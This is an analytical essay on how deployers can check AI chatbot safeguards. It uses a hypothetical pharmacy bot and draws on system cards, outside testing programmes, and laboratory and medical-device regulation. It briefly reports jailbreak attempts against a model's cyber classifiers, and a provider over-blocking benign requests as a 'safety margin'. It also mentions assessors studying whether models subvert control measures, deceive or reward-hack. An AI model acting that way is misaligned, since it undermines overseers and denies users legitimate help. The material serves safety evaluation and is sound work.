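| System card | A named model behaved in a certain way in tests, with certain safeguards | The provider | Descriptions of tests and their results, seldom the full test cases |
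| Supplier's declaration of conformity (ISO/IEC 17050) | A named product meets a list of stated requirements | The supplier, through a person authorised to sign | The signed declaration, and the supporting file if the supplier shares it |
| Management-system certificate (ISO/IEC 42001) | An organisation manages its AI work in the way the standard requires | An outside certification body | A certificate and a statement of what it covers |
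| Contractual warranty | The service will do what the contract describes | The provider, as a party to the contract | A legal claim if the promise fails, but no test results unless the contract calls for them |

A system card is a report that a provider publishes with a model, covering the model's abilities, risks and safeguards. It usually contains more information for a deployer about performance than the other documents do, but the provider decides what goes into it. It may also include tests by outsiders, as Fable 5's card did.

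A supplier's declaration of conformity is much shorter. ISO/IEC 17050, a 2004 international standard that applies to all kinds of products, requires the supplier to identify the product, list the requirements it meets, and date and sign the statement. The supplier must also keep documents that support the claim. Anyone can therefore see what the supplier has promised, but the promise covers only the listed requirements. The supplier could write those requirements itself, and if none of them mentioned medicines, the declaration could be true but of no use to the pharmacy.

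ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation governs its AI work, including how it assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and corrects problems. Auditors from a certification body examine policies and records but do not test a chatbot's answers. They normally return each year.

A warranty determines who bears the loss when a promise fails. Standard terms often disclaim promises about a model's answers, but a large customer may be able to negotiate a narrow one, such as a promise that the self-harm filter will run on every request and that the provider will give 30 days' notice before changing it. Even without any guarantee about the answers, this would be useful because it would give the pharmacy more reason to think that the system card's results apply to the service it buys.

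### How to read an attestation

The pharmacy needs an attestation to include the version tested, the interface, the harms covered, the test method, the failure rate and the date. Anthropic's documents for its Fable models, which are more detailed than many, show why each of these matters.

It is easy to apply a test result to the wrong version of a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model that the company released with two levels of safeguards, so a result for how well Fable refuses dangerous requests may not hold for Mythos. In an outside test of Fable 5's safeguards, the security firm 10a Labs tried for 20 hours to get ransomware written and failed, but SC Media reports that the model behind the safeguards was Opus 4.8. The test therefore provides some evidence about the filters but very little about Fable 5.

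The interface should be the API, since that is what the pharmacy buys. If the document does not name one, the pharmacy should ask.

Safeguards often cover a narrower list of harms than a title like "cyber safeguards" implies. Anthropic's description of Fable 5's safeguards sets out four categories of request, from prohibited uses such as ransomware to benign ones such as debugging, and explains which of them its classifiers aim to block. The classifiers are not meant to cover fraud and scams unless they involve malware or some other cyber element. Anthropic also acknowledges that it blocks many low-risk requests, and some benign ones, as a "safety margin". Before signing, a firm building a tool for security staff would want to know about the extra blocking, and a bank that had assumed "cyber" included phone scams would want to know about the fraud exclusion.

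The meaning of a failure rate depends on how it was measured. The production system in Cunningham and colleagues' study had one high-risk failure in 198,000 attempts, but that is not an attacker's chance of success, because anyone who finds a working method can reuse and share it. For deliberate attacks, the hours of skilled work needed to find the first such method are more informative. For ordinary use, the pharmacy needs the share of relevant conversations that fail, and even a provider's figure from real traffic may not carry over. Sharma and colleagues found that their filters' extra refusals were more noticeable on questions about chemistry, which a pharmacy's customers often ask.

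A claim of "no universal jailbreaks" also does not rule out narrower ones, like the two that the public programme found in Fable 5. Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is, and has proposed a five-level scale for cyber cases, from informational to critical. Until providers share such a scale, the pharmacy cannot assume that they all mean the same thing by "no serious failures".

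The date of a provider's documentation matters because both the document and the safeguards it describes can change quickly. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June and revised it on 11 June, partly to correct figures that said "Mythos" instead of "Fable". The company also warns that Fable 5's classifiers may change in response to feedback, so a description that was accurate in June may be out of date by autumn.

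The pharmacy could use a statement like this invented one: "On 3 March we tested model version 12 through the API, with the self-harm filter at its default setting. Clinicians wrote 2,000 conversations of up to ten messages in English, and 60 received an unsafe reply." A 3% failure rate is unwelcome, but the pharmacy can compare it with its own crisis threshold and decide whether to add a safeguard. It could not do this if the provider said only that the model was "extensively tested for safety".

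### Objections and replies

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is some evidence of whether anyone is responsible for testing the next version of a product, which a test result cannot show. Critics rightly point out that a genuine certificate does not prove that the product performs safely. An organisation can assess the risk of wrong doses, record its decision and review it every year, and still sell a bot that gives wrong doses. The pharmacy should therefore want both the certificate and test results.

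A provider's claims about a model may also not hold for the deployer's product, and how much this limits the deployer's reliance on the provider depends on the harm. The pharmacy cannot rely on the provider's claims about doses, because no provider has tested the bot against its leaflets. It can rely on the provider more for weapons, since it is unlikely to need an exception and can ask the provider to confirm that the tested filters run on its API traffic.

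The more general worry is that providers profit from the models they grade. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence against the cynical view that they always put profit first, because the company gave up a planned launch shortly before its developer conference. But outsiders can't tell how many other models came just as close to the bar and were released. Deployers have a conflict of interest too. The pharmacy wants to launch, and its own managers would decide whether its bot had passed.

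Unlike the pharmacy, however, a provider can define what counts as breaking its safeguard. Soon after Fable 5's launch, a hacker claimed to have got past its protections with a prompt. Anthropic said this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. The company may well have been right, since many claimed jailbreaks produce nothing dangerous. But it was judging its own product, and the field has no agreed measure of jailbreak severity.

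Selective reporting is a harder problem to address because a deployer cannot see the tests that a provider left out. Providers do sometimes publish unflattering results. Anthropic reported the 44% refusal rate, the programming error and the experts' later success, and nobody could have forced it to include the footnote. A deployer can also check whether any measures in last year's system card are missing from this year's. Neither guarantees complete reporting, so it also matters what providers have promised to test and disclose.

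*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. A company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores.

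The grades cover written commitments, and a company's practice can be better or worse. Anthropic scored only 10% for outside verification of its deployment measures, though government testers had attacked its classifiers. xAI committed to sharing evaluation results but then released Grok 4 without a model card. Anthropic also replaced the graded policy with a new version in February 2026. These policies deal with catastrophic risks, so even a perfect score would give the pharmacy no information about doses.

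The 12 companies scored poorly throughout on deployment measures, which are filters, monitoring and other safeguards against misuse. No company offered proof that its measures would meet its own targets, and the best score on that criterion was 25%. None set a clear numerical target, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. Only OpenAI and G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, described any process for outsiders to verify these measures, and both left themselves free to decide whether to use it. All 12 scored zero on whether they commit not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

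## The case for independent verification

Both the provider and the deployer gain when a safeguard passes its tests, because the provider can sell the model and the deployer can launch the product. This can affect the result even if both are honest. Testing involves many small judgements, such as whether a vague reply about ibuprofen counts as unsafe, and people who want to launch soon tend to make them in the safeguard's favour. On this view, someone with nothing to gain from a pass should do the testing, or at least repeat part of it.

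Deployers also often lack the skill to assess AI systems themselves. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a method for outside assessment, says that many organisations that develop or deploy AI lack the capacity or resources to design their own assessments. Martin Saerbeck of AIQURIS, a testing firm, called running tests and computing numbers "the easy part" in a comment published by the AI Verify Foundation, a nonprofit subsidiary of a Singapore government agency. He said the hard part was knowing which tests to run and how to interpret the results.

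One outside test can also serve many buyers. Suppose a software company sells the same chatbot to 200 pharmacy chains, and a proper test of the parts they share costs $100,000. If each chain pays $500, all of them get a better test than ten employees could improvise in a morning. Each chain would still have to check its own instructions and leaflets. A chain choosing between two suppliers could also compare their results if the testers measured the same things in the same way, but that is not yet guaranteed. The AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* reports that participants in a Singapore trial asked for standards that would lead two testers of the same system to the same outcome.

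### What makes a tester independent

Kim and colleagues define a third party as people outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, this definition would include a colleague from another department. A stricter definition requires a separate organisation, but even that organisation can depend on the company it is testing. Its degree of independence depends on who pays, who sets the scope, what access the tester gets and who may publish the results.

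A firm that earns most of its income from one client has a lot to lose by giving that client a failing result. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) includes the criterion that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially.

The company can also get a pass from an honest evaluator by limiting what the evaluator tests. If the pharmacy hires a firm to check adult doses but not children's, the firm can do excellent work and still never see the most dangerous replies.

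Access is harder to get right, because it tends to conflict with independence. Kim and colleagues note that outside auditors may lack critical data and information, while internal auditors may have conflicts of interest. For example, a tester who needs the pharmacy's conversation logs has to stay on good terms with the pharmacy.

Finally, if the company can suppress a bad report, the public will see only the good ones, however honest the tester is.

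A tester can be independent without being competent, and Anthropic lists expertise as a separate requirement. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, also said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

### Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot

In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation and its parent agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), launched a trial of outside testing that matched 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes what the pairs did between March and May.

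The organisers thought that most work on AI testing concentrated on models and neglected the applications built from them, and they set the pilot's ground rules accordingly. Each application had to use at least one language model or multimodal model (one that also handles material such as images), and had to be live or in preparation for launch. The testing had to be technical, not a review of the organisation's procedures, and had to cover the application as well as the underlying model. The testers had to come from an organisation that had neither built nor deployed the application.

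The participants came from nine countries or territories and ten industries, including banking, healthcare and technology. Their applications summarised documents, extracted data, translated, wrote code and answered questions. Twelve of the 17 applications served the organisation's own staff, and five served outside users. A person was involved in the work of 12 of the 17. The pharmacy's bot, which answers customers directly, would have been unusual in this group.

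Deciding what to test took effort. Most deployers were interested in accuracy and robustness, rules specific to their use, and content safety. The testers most often used cases written for the application, and many added red teaming or simulated conversations to reach unusual situations. They rarely used ready-made benchmark datasets, except to check content safety in applications for outside users. They relied mainly on human reviewers and other language models to score the answers.

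The pilot produced four recommendations:

1. **Test what matters in the setting.** The deployer and tester should spend time at the start deciding which risks are relevant and which are not.
2. **Expect to create the test data.** None of the participants had the right dataset to hand, so people and AI had to write realistic, hostile and unusual cases.
3. **Look inside the application.** If the pharmacy's bot retrieves the wrong leaflet and then quotes it accurately, checking the retrieval step shows where the fault lies. For agents, the pilot considered such checks a necessity.
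4. **Use language models as judges, with care.** People cannot mark everything, but they need to check the automatic judge against their own marking.

The second recommendation somewhat limits the case for outsiders. A testing firm won't already have a set of questions about blood thinners, so the pharmacists still have to help write one. Participants stressed that human experts are needed at every stage. Safeer Mohiuddin of Guardrails AI, one of the testing firms, also said that companies must carefully define both the behaviour they want and the behaviour they don't.

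The pilot's main purpose was to record emerging practice in testing. It therefore shows that outsiders can test finished applications within a few months, but not that they find more faults than a competent deployer would. The deployers also volunteered, and companies that volunteer for inspection are probably more careful than most.

#### The sandbox and the accreditation scheme

The pilot became a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, on 7 July 2025, according to the OECD. A deployer chooses a tester after commercial discussions, the two have three months to finish the work, and the organisers publish a case study. The AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange @ ISE and ATxSummit 2026* gives a total of 30 applications from 14 sectors by May 2026. That total appears to include the pilot's 17, since the latest group had 13. If so, the sandbox added only 13 applications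 in about ten months.

Some of the 13 closely resemble the pharmacy's bot. Guardrails AI tested a chatbot at Changi General Hospital that gives junior doctors the hospital group's guidelines on diagnosis, treatment and medication doses. The testing firm Vulcan examined a retail chatbot that is allowed to answer only from approved company FAQs. It also tested a Thai bank group's internal chatbot in Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai written in Roman letters. AIDX, another testing firm, examined a chatbot that offers early emotional support to children and young people.

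Singapore has also begun to accredit testers. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reports that the first five accredited firms, announced on 14 October, were AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. Each accreditation lasts a year and covers particular kinds of testing, so a firm accredited to test customer-service chatbots may not be accredited to test agents.

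Fion Lee-Madan of Asenion, a testing firm, said that accreditation lets firms prove both their competence and their independence. The criteria in the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* support the claim about competence better than the one about independence. They cover technical skill (checked against guidelines such as Singapore's Starter Kit), track record, finances, capacity and scope of business, but not who pays for a particular test or who may publish the results.

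### Common Sense Media's test of ChatGPT for Teens

A tester can also check a company's public promises without being hired by it. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for users aged 13 to 17 that included alerts to parents and a tutoring mode for schoolwork. Common Sense Media, an American advocacy group, had tested ChatGPT in July and early August on accounts registered to teenagers, and it repeated the tests after the launch. The report *ChatGPT for Teens*, published in October by the group's testing arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, covers more than 4,000 prompts, about half of them sent before the launch.

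For the crisis tests, three child and adolescent psychiatrists read 390 mental-health prompts and decided that 201 called for a crisis resource, such as a helpline or a referral to a professional. Testers then recorded what each reply offered. Because the psychiatrists judged the prompts before anyone saw the replies, the testers could not change the standard to suit the results.

| Share of the 201 replies that | Before launch | After launch |
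|---|---|---|
| named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| referred the teenager to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| offered any crisis resource | 77% | 74% |
| suggested involving a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

ChatGPT therefore missed about one in four warranted referrals after the launch. For suicide and self-harm, it offered some resource in 88% of cases in both periods, below the institute's 95% threshold. It also gave a crisis resource for 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, none of which needed one. But it generally did not help users harm themselves or engage in disordered eating, it refused explicit sexual role-play, and clinicians judged much of its advice sound. The institute still rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

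The two periods were consecutive, so a change in the underlying model could explain some of the difference. The institute acknowledges this, and also that it did not measure how often its scorers agreed. The drop from 77% to 74% is too small to support much of a conclusion about the teen mode, but it is much clearer that both periods fell short of 95%.

#### The dispute over parental alerts

Testers created more than a dozen new teen accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and held conversations of up to an hour in which they openly disclosed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. No parent received an alert. Two older accounts, which testers had used for weeks, triggered a total of four alerts. The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend more on an account's history than on the severity of what a teenager writes.

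OpenAI offered another explanation when it reviewed a draft for factual errors, telling the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) quotes the company as saying that most of the testing may have ended before the controls were active, "making their findings inaccurate". The institute checked its records, found that some accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, and stood by its interpretation.

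Both explanations predict that new accounts will send no alerts and old ones will, because the old accounts had also been linked for longer. Only the new accounts past the three-hour mark can help distinguish the explanations, and the institute does not state how many there were. Repeating the test on accounts linked a week earlier but never used would settle most of the dispute. OpenAI has updated its help page to mention the delay. Parents who linked an account before then had no good way to know that the alerts would not work that evening.

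*Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI also disputed other findings. The company said its larger-scale data showed more hotline resources reaching users under 18 during the period. That may be true without contradicting the institute's result, because the institute measured how often ChatGPT made a referral when one was warranted. The number of hotlines shown can rise because more teenagers are in distress or because the chatbot offers hotlines to people who don't need them.

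Testers also used accounts registered to 19-year-olds and told ChatGPT for seven days that they were 13, but it never moved those accounts into the teen mode. OpenAI replied that its age prediction can take up to two weeks. The test was therefore too short to show that the feature fails, but it does show that a 13-year-old could go a week without the full protections.

The disagreement over Study Hours, a period in which new chats start in tutoring mode, is about what the feature should do. The institute criticised it because teenagers can leave tutoring mode during the hours their parents set. OpenAI said it designed the feature this way after consulting education experts and teenagers. The feature passes verification because it meets its specification, but it fails validation if parents need it to keep teenagers in tutoring mode.

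By the criteria above, Common Sense Media was independent in setting its scope and deciding what to publish, and OpenAI had no say over the rating. Its funding is less independent because it receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates. The harsh rating suggests that this money did not make the group lenient here. An advocacy group may also gain attention by finding faults, so its methods deserve as much scrutiny as a company's.

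Limited access was the weakest point of the testing. The testers used ordinary accounts, so they could only infer why an alert had not arrived, whereas someone inside OpenAI could have looked up the reason.

### Embedded assessors and the White House accord

In late 2026 the leading AI companies began giving outsiders internal access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving employee-like access to a six-person team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The team has company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company cannot veto what the team publishes, although it can require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

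OpenAI followed with narrower arrangements. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, of 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes sending six people for four months to study whether models try to subvert the measures meant to control them or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing what the developers wanted).

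The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a third arrangement. According to Anthropic, which signed it, the companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. A company could meet that pledge with an arrangement as deep as METR's at Anthropic or with a much narrower one.

| Arrangement | Access | Scope | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like, with internal tools | Broad: safety practices and commitments, incidents, models and their training | METR publishes; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
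| Assessors at OpenAI | On site, within agreed limits | A particular set of questions for each assessor | Assessors publish; OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Auditors under the accord | Left open by the pledge to "partner with independent external auditors or evaluators" | Left open | Left open |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but agrees that the pilot falls short of Altman's pledge. He thinks the pilot plausibly meets the accord, which asks for less. Apollo did obtain the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which helps readers tell whether an assessor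 found nothing wrong or was not allowed to look.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and close ties to the companies, and Anthropic could withdraw any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. The article appeared a month before Anthropic announced the terms of its arrangement with METR, and the lack of a veto in those terms addresses part of the criticism. The point about authority still applies. Anthropic's chief executive compared the plan to supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisor. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments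 of around $71 million in six months, which should make it less dependent on any one company's fees.

An earlier METR review shows what an outsider with access can contribute. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version of the report put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was not false, and outsiders without access could not have noticed that it was less informative than it could have been. But Brinsa complains that the public received METR's verdict without most of the evidence, so readers now have to trust METR instead of Anthropic.

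### Who examines deployments?

These arrangements examine providers. METR's team may learn a lot about how Anthropic trains and monitors Claude, but it won't find out that the pharmacy loaded last year's leaflets or left its self-harm filter off. An auditor might include the consumer products that the accord's signatories run themselves, but the accord does not cover the thousands of companies that build on their models.

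One argument for embedding assessors applies equally to deployers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model from outside is not enough, partly because many risks depend as much on the procedures, controls and norms around the model as on the model itself. Apollo offers embedded assessments, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Still, no test of the model can show whether a pharmacist answers a handover at nine in the evening, because that depends on the pharmacy's procedures.

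Outsiders mostly examine two kinds of deployment. Campaigners test famous consumer products, as in the study of seven chatbots' voting information, and programmes like Singapore's test deployers who volunteer. A mid-sized company with a carelessly deployed chatbot is unlikely to be in either group. Government institutes have begun to consider the problem. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, points to a paper by its Singaporean counterpart on testing AI systems rather than models.

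Kim and colleagues propose a method that would cover deployers. An outside assessor interviews everyone from managers to affected users, compares the organisation's work with a table of good practices, examines the system's results, and writes a report with recommendations. They tried the method on a document-tagging tool at a large company and on a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and asked six experts for their opinion. The evidence is early and comes mainly from the people who designed the method, but it suggests that one procedure can work in very different organisations.

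Assurance, as the term is used here, differs from an audit. An audit looks for failures after deployment, while assurance starts earlier and helps the organisation improve. Deployers will probably resist assurance less, but it can make it harder for assessors to stay independent. An assessor who advised a pharmacy on its crisis instructions will find it awkward to fail them later.

Outsiders can test a chatbot on a public website without announcing themselves, much as the US Government Accountability Office covertly tests public programmes. The deployer then has no chance to prepare a special version for the test.

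### Problems of the audit market

Cost is the most obvious difficulty. Nicolas Miailhe of PRISM Eval, a testing firm, complained after the Singapore pilot about "the cost and complexity" of arranging tests, especially for organisations without deep expertise or large security budgets. Hiring an outside firm would not save the pharmacy much work either, since pharmacists would still have to write and mark the dose questions. When many deployers buy the same product, they can share the cost of testing it, but a deployer that has built something unusual must bear the whole cost. An outside test would be a waste of money for a bot that only gives opening hours.

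There are also too few qualified testers. The AI Verify Foundation describes the supply of technical testing services as "nascent", and the firms that Singapore later accredited carried out nine of the sandbox's latest 13 tests. METR is an assessor at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Free accreditation may draw in more firms, but training people who understand both medicine and language models will take time. Until then, it makes sense to reserve outside testing for products that could seriously hurt someone.

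A harder problem to fix is that companies usually choose their own auditors. In the sandbox the deployer picks its tester, and Anthropic and OpenAI picked their own assessors. A firm known for harsh reports may lose business to a more lenient one, even if no client asks for leniency. Conflict-of-interest rules help, and OpenAI's protocols include disclosures and cooling-off periods. It would be better for someone else to choose the tester. The 200 pharmacy chains could have their trade association appoint and pay one, or a regulator could assign one. Medical laboratories undergo a related check called proficiency testing, in which an outside body sends them samples to analyse.

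Outside results also go out of date. Under Singapore's accreditation terms, an assessment does not cover later changes to the system. The 12-month validity applies to the testing firm's accreditation, but a buyer could easily mistake it for a year's guarantee of the tested chatbot. Common Sense Media's test was still running when the system changed, because OpenAI's alerts about eating disorders went live on 10 September, more than two weeks into the second round. If an outside test takes three months and the pharmacy edits its bot's instructions every month, the report will describe an old version of the bot. The outside tester can reduce the problem by leaving its cases and marking guide with the pharmacy's staff, who can repeat the test after each change. Because the staff will then have seen the questions, the tester should keep some back for its next visit.

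That arrangement depends on staff continuing to test, and a certificate may persuade them that they no longer need to. Singapore's terms are meant to prevent this by excluding differences between deployments and problems connecting the system to other companies' software, and by leaving the buyer responsible for accepting the remaining risk. But a manager who sees the tester's logo on a supplier's website may never read the terms. A certificate for the pharmacy's bot would be safer if its first page listed what the tester had not examined, starting with whether anyone answers handovers at night.

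## The case for dividing the duty, as medical regulation does

The deployer, the provider and an outside tester can each check something that the others can't. On a fourth view, this means that no one party can validate the whole product, so each should validate what only it can, and the rules should specify who is responsible for what.

American regulators have long divided the duty of checking medical tests. The company that makes a blood test must show that the test works for its intended use. The laboratory that buys it must then show that it works there, and an outside body checks the laboratory through proficiency testing.

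### What the manufacturer must validate

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including many of the tests that laboratories buy. Its quality rules for manufacturers changed on 2 February 2026 and now incorporate ISO 13485, an international standard for medical device makers, according to FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026).

The standard requires design validation, which means showing that the finished product meets the requirements of its intended use. *Verification and validation* (2016), a set of slides from the British standards body BSI, reproduces the clause. The manufacturer must write a plan that includes methods, acceptance criteria and, where appropriate, a reason for the sample size. It must test units from the first production runs or their equivalent, and finish validation before releasing the product to customers. If the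 device must connect to another device, the manufacturer must test the two together. Design validation is much like an acceptance test, except that the manufacturer carries it out.

BSI also describes a manufacturer that moved to a new factory and tried to prove that its process still worked. It tested only its best-selling product, as if that represented the whole range. Its plan called for 57 units with no failures. It made 200 instead, and four failed, but it declared the process valid because 196 passes were more than 57. The pharmacy would make the same mistake if it kept adding prompts until it had enough good answers.

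Device law is less helpful for deciding who counts as the manufacturer of a chatbot. The regulation covers makers of finished devices and exempts makers of components. FDA's *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024) requires the finished-device maker to keep assessing its suppliers, and warns that a supplier's certificate may not be adequate assurance without further evaluation. Inspectors can now read a manufacturer's audits of its suppliers, according to FDA's FAQ, *Quality Management System Regulation* (2026). An ISO 13485 certificate does not exempt the manufacturer from inspection.

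A model sold through an API is closer to a component than to a finished device. On a strict reading of the comparison, the pharmacy is therefore the manufacturer, because it combined the model, filters and leaflets into a product. That would put too much of a burden on most deployers and exempt the provider, which is the only party able to test some of the safeguards properly. Dividing the duty for AI therefore requires departing from device law on this point and making the provider validate its model and filters for the uses it sells them for.

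### Simulated use with ordinary customers

Manufacturers also have to test the device with ordinary users. In guidance from February 2016, the FDA recommends watching representative users carry out realistic tasks with the final design and labelling. It asks for at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users, and treats lay people and health professionals as separate groups, along with children and adults. The manufacturer's employees should not take part unless all of the device's users are employees, which is rare. Participants should get no training if real customers would get none.

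The manufacturer decides in advance what counts as success on each task. It includes rare tasks if a mistake could cause serious harm. Observers record errors and "close calls", in which someone nearly causes harm but notices in time, and interview the participants afterwards. They need both observation and interviews because people often don't notice their own mistakes.

For the pharmacy, this might mean recruiting 15 customers and, separately, 15 of the pharmacists who would take over conversations. The pharmacists may be employees, since everyone who uses the system in that role is one, but the ten staff members who wrote the original prompts could not stand in for customers. A tester hands a customer a box of blood thinners, tells her to imagine that she takes them and has a sore knee, and asks her to find out from the bot how much ibuprofen she can have. The tester doesn't tell her to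 mention the blood thinner. If she doesn't mention it and the bot doesn't ask, the tester has found the gap that the pharmacy's written dose criterion missed. The tester then asks what she would take, because she might misread even a correct reply.

Fifteen people can expose only fairly common problems. If each user independently has a chance *p* of running into a problem, the chance that at least one of 15 does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^15.

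| Share of users who would meet the problem | Chance that it appears at least once among 15 people |
|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 96% |
| 1 in 10 | 79% |
| 1 in 20 | 54% |
| 1 in 100 | 14% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% |

The FDA's figure of 15 comes from a 2003 study by Faulkner, in which 60 people used the same piece of software. Groups of 15 drawn from them found 97% of the known problems on average, and never less than 90%. Groups of five averaged 86%, but one group found only 55%. These percentages cover only known problems, so the study cannot show how many rarer ones all 60 people missed.

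The FDA also warns that the assumptions behind such calculations don't hold in practice, because people differ in skill and some problems are subtler than others. It uses the exercise to find out why people make mistakes, not to estimate how often. The pharmacy could therefore learn a lot about confusing wording and forgotten medicines, but it would need another method to find a fault that affects one conversation in a thousand.

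The FDA requires a manufacturer that responds to a serious error by rewriting the instructions to show, with new test data, that the new instructions reduce the risk. This rule would be particularly useful for chatbots, because companies often respond to a chatbot's mistakes by adding a disclaimer. Under this rule, the pharmacy could add "tell us about your other medicines" to the chat window, but it would have to watch more customers to see whether they did.

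### What the laboratory must show for itself

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), a federal agency, sets the conditions that American laboratories must meet. Under 42 CFR 493.1253, a laboratory that introduces an unmodified test cleared or approved by the FDA must show that its own performance with the test is comparable to the manufacturer's before it reports any patient's result. CMS's *Verification of Performance Specifications*, a brochure for laboratories, sets out the steps. The third column below applies them to the pharmacy's bot.

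| What the laboratory must show | How it can show this | The pharmacy's equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy:** results are correct | Test samples with known values and compare the results with the manufacturer's stated limits | Run conversations with agreed right answers and compare the failure rate with the provider's |
| **Precision:** the same sample gives comparable results | Repeat samples within a run and on different days, with several members of staff | Repeat each conversation on different days, with several people typing |
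| **Reportable range:** very high and very low results are accurate | Test samples at both ends of the manufacturer's range, and report only results within the range verified | Test the longest conversations and youngest patients the bot will deal with, and pass anything beyond those limits to a person |
| **Normal values:** the manufacturer's normal range fits the laboratory's patients | Check an appropriate number of samples, taking account of age and sex where relevant | Check that answers suit the pharmacy's own customers, who may be older than the provider's test users and take more medicines |

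The manufacturer may supply a procedure and samples and help with the verification, but the laboratory remains responsible for carrying it out. The laboratory's director must approve the procedure, and its staff must take part. The director and a senior technical specialist must also decide how many samples to use, since CMS doesn't set a number. Similarly, a provider could send the pharmacy 500 conversations about suicide, with marked replies and instructions. The pharmacy would still have to run them through its own website, and a named person would have to approve the results.

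A laboratory that owns several identical instruments must verify each one. The pharmacy would likewise have to test both its website and its phone app, even if both used the same model. Laboratories don't have to verify the simplest tests, known in the rules as "waived" tests, and a regulator could reasonably exempt a bot that only gives opening hours.

#### When the laboratory changes the test

Under the same CMS rule, a laboratory that modifies a test cannot rely on the manufacturer's figures and must establish the test's performance itself. The requirements cover more characteristics than those for an unmodified test, including analytical sensitivity (the smallest amount of a substance that the test can detect) and analytical specificity (the extent to which the test measures only that substance). The laboratory must also document what can interfere with the result, such as a patient's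 medicines.

These have fairly natural counterparts in the pharmacy's crisis safeguard. Sensitivity would be the faintest sign of suicidal thinking that the bot can detect. Specificity would be whether the safeguard avoids triggering when a customer says her headache is killing her. Misspellings, slang and mixed languages might interfere with both.

CMS's *State Operations Manual Appendix C* (2025), which guides laboratory inspectors, defines a modification as any change that could affect performance. Its examples include skipping a step, changing a dilution, moving the cutoff between positive and negative, and using a screening test for diagnosis. A laboratory also has the heavier duty if it developed the test in-house or if the manufacturer gives no performance specifications.

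By this definition, the pharmacy has modified almost everything. Its system prompt and leaflets change the model's answers, and a new filter threshold is a new cutoff. The provider may also have given no figures for advice about medicines. Verification, the lighter duty, would therefore apply to very few chatbots, perhaps only to ready-made ones with fixed settings. Most deployers would have to establish performance from scratch, though a company that buys a tested model probably expects not to. A provider could spare pharmacies much of this work by selling them a configuration with locked settings and published results.

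#### Daily controls and outside samples

Laboratories keep checking a test after they start using it on patients. They usually run control samples each day they test patients, although CMS lets them design their own plan for some tests if they assess the risks. For many instruments, they must also check the calibration at least every six months. They repeat that check after replacing critical parts or switching completely to new reagents (the chemicals the test uses), unless they can show that the new reagents make no difference.

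A control sample has to go through every step that a patient's sample does, so an instrument's electronic self-check, which covers only part of the process, does not count as a control. For the same reason, the pharmacy should not rely on a dashboard that lists its self-harm filter as "on". Each morning, someone could send the live bot a message that should produce a helpline number and a handover, and check whether both arrive.

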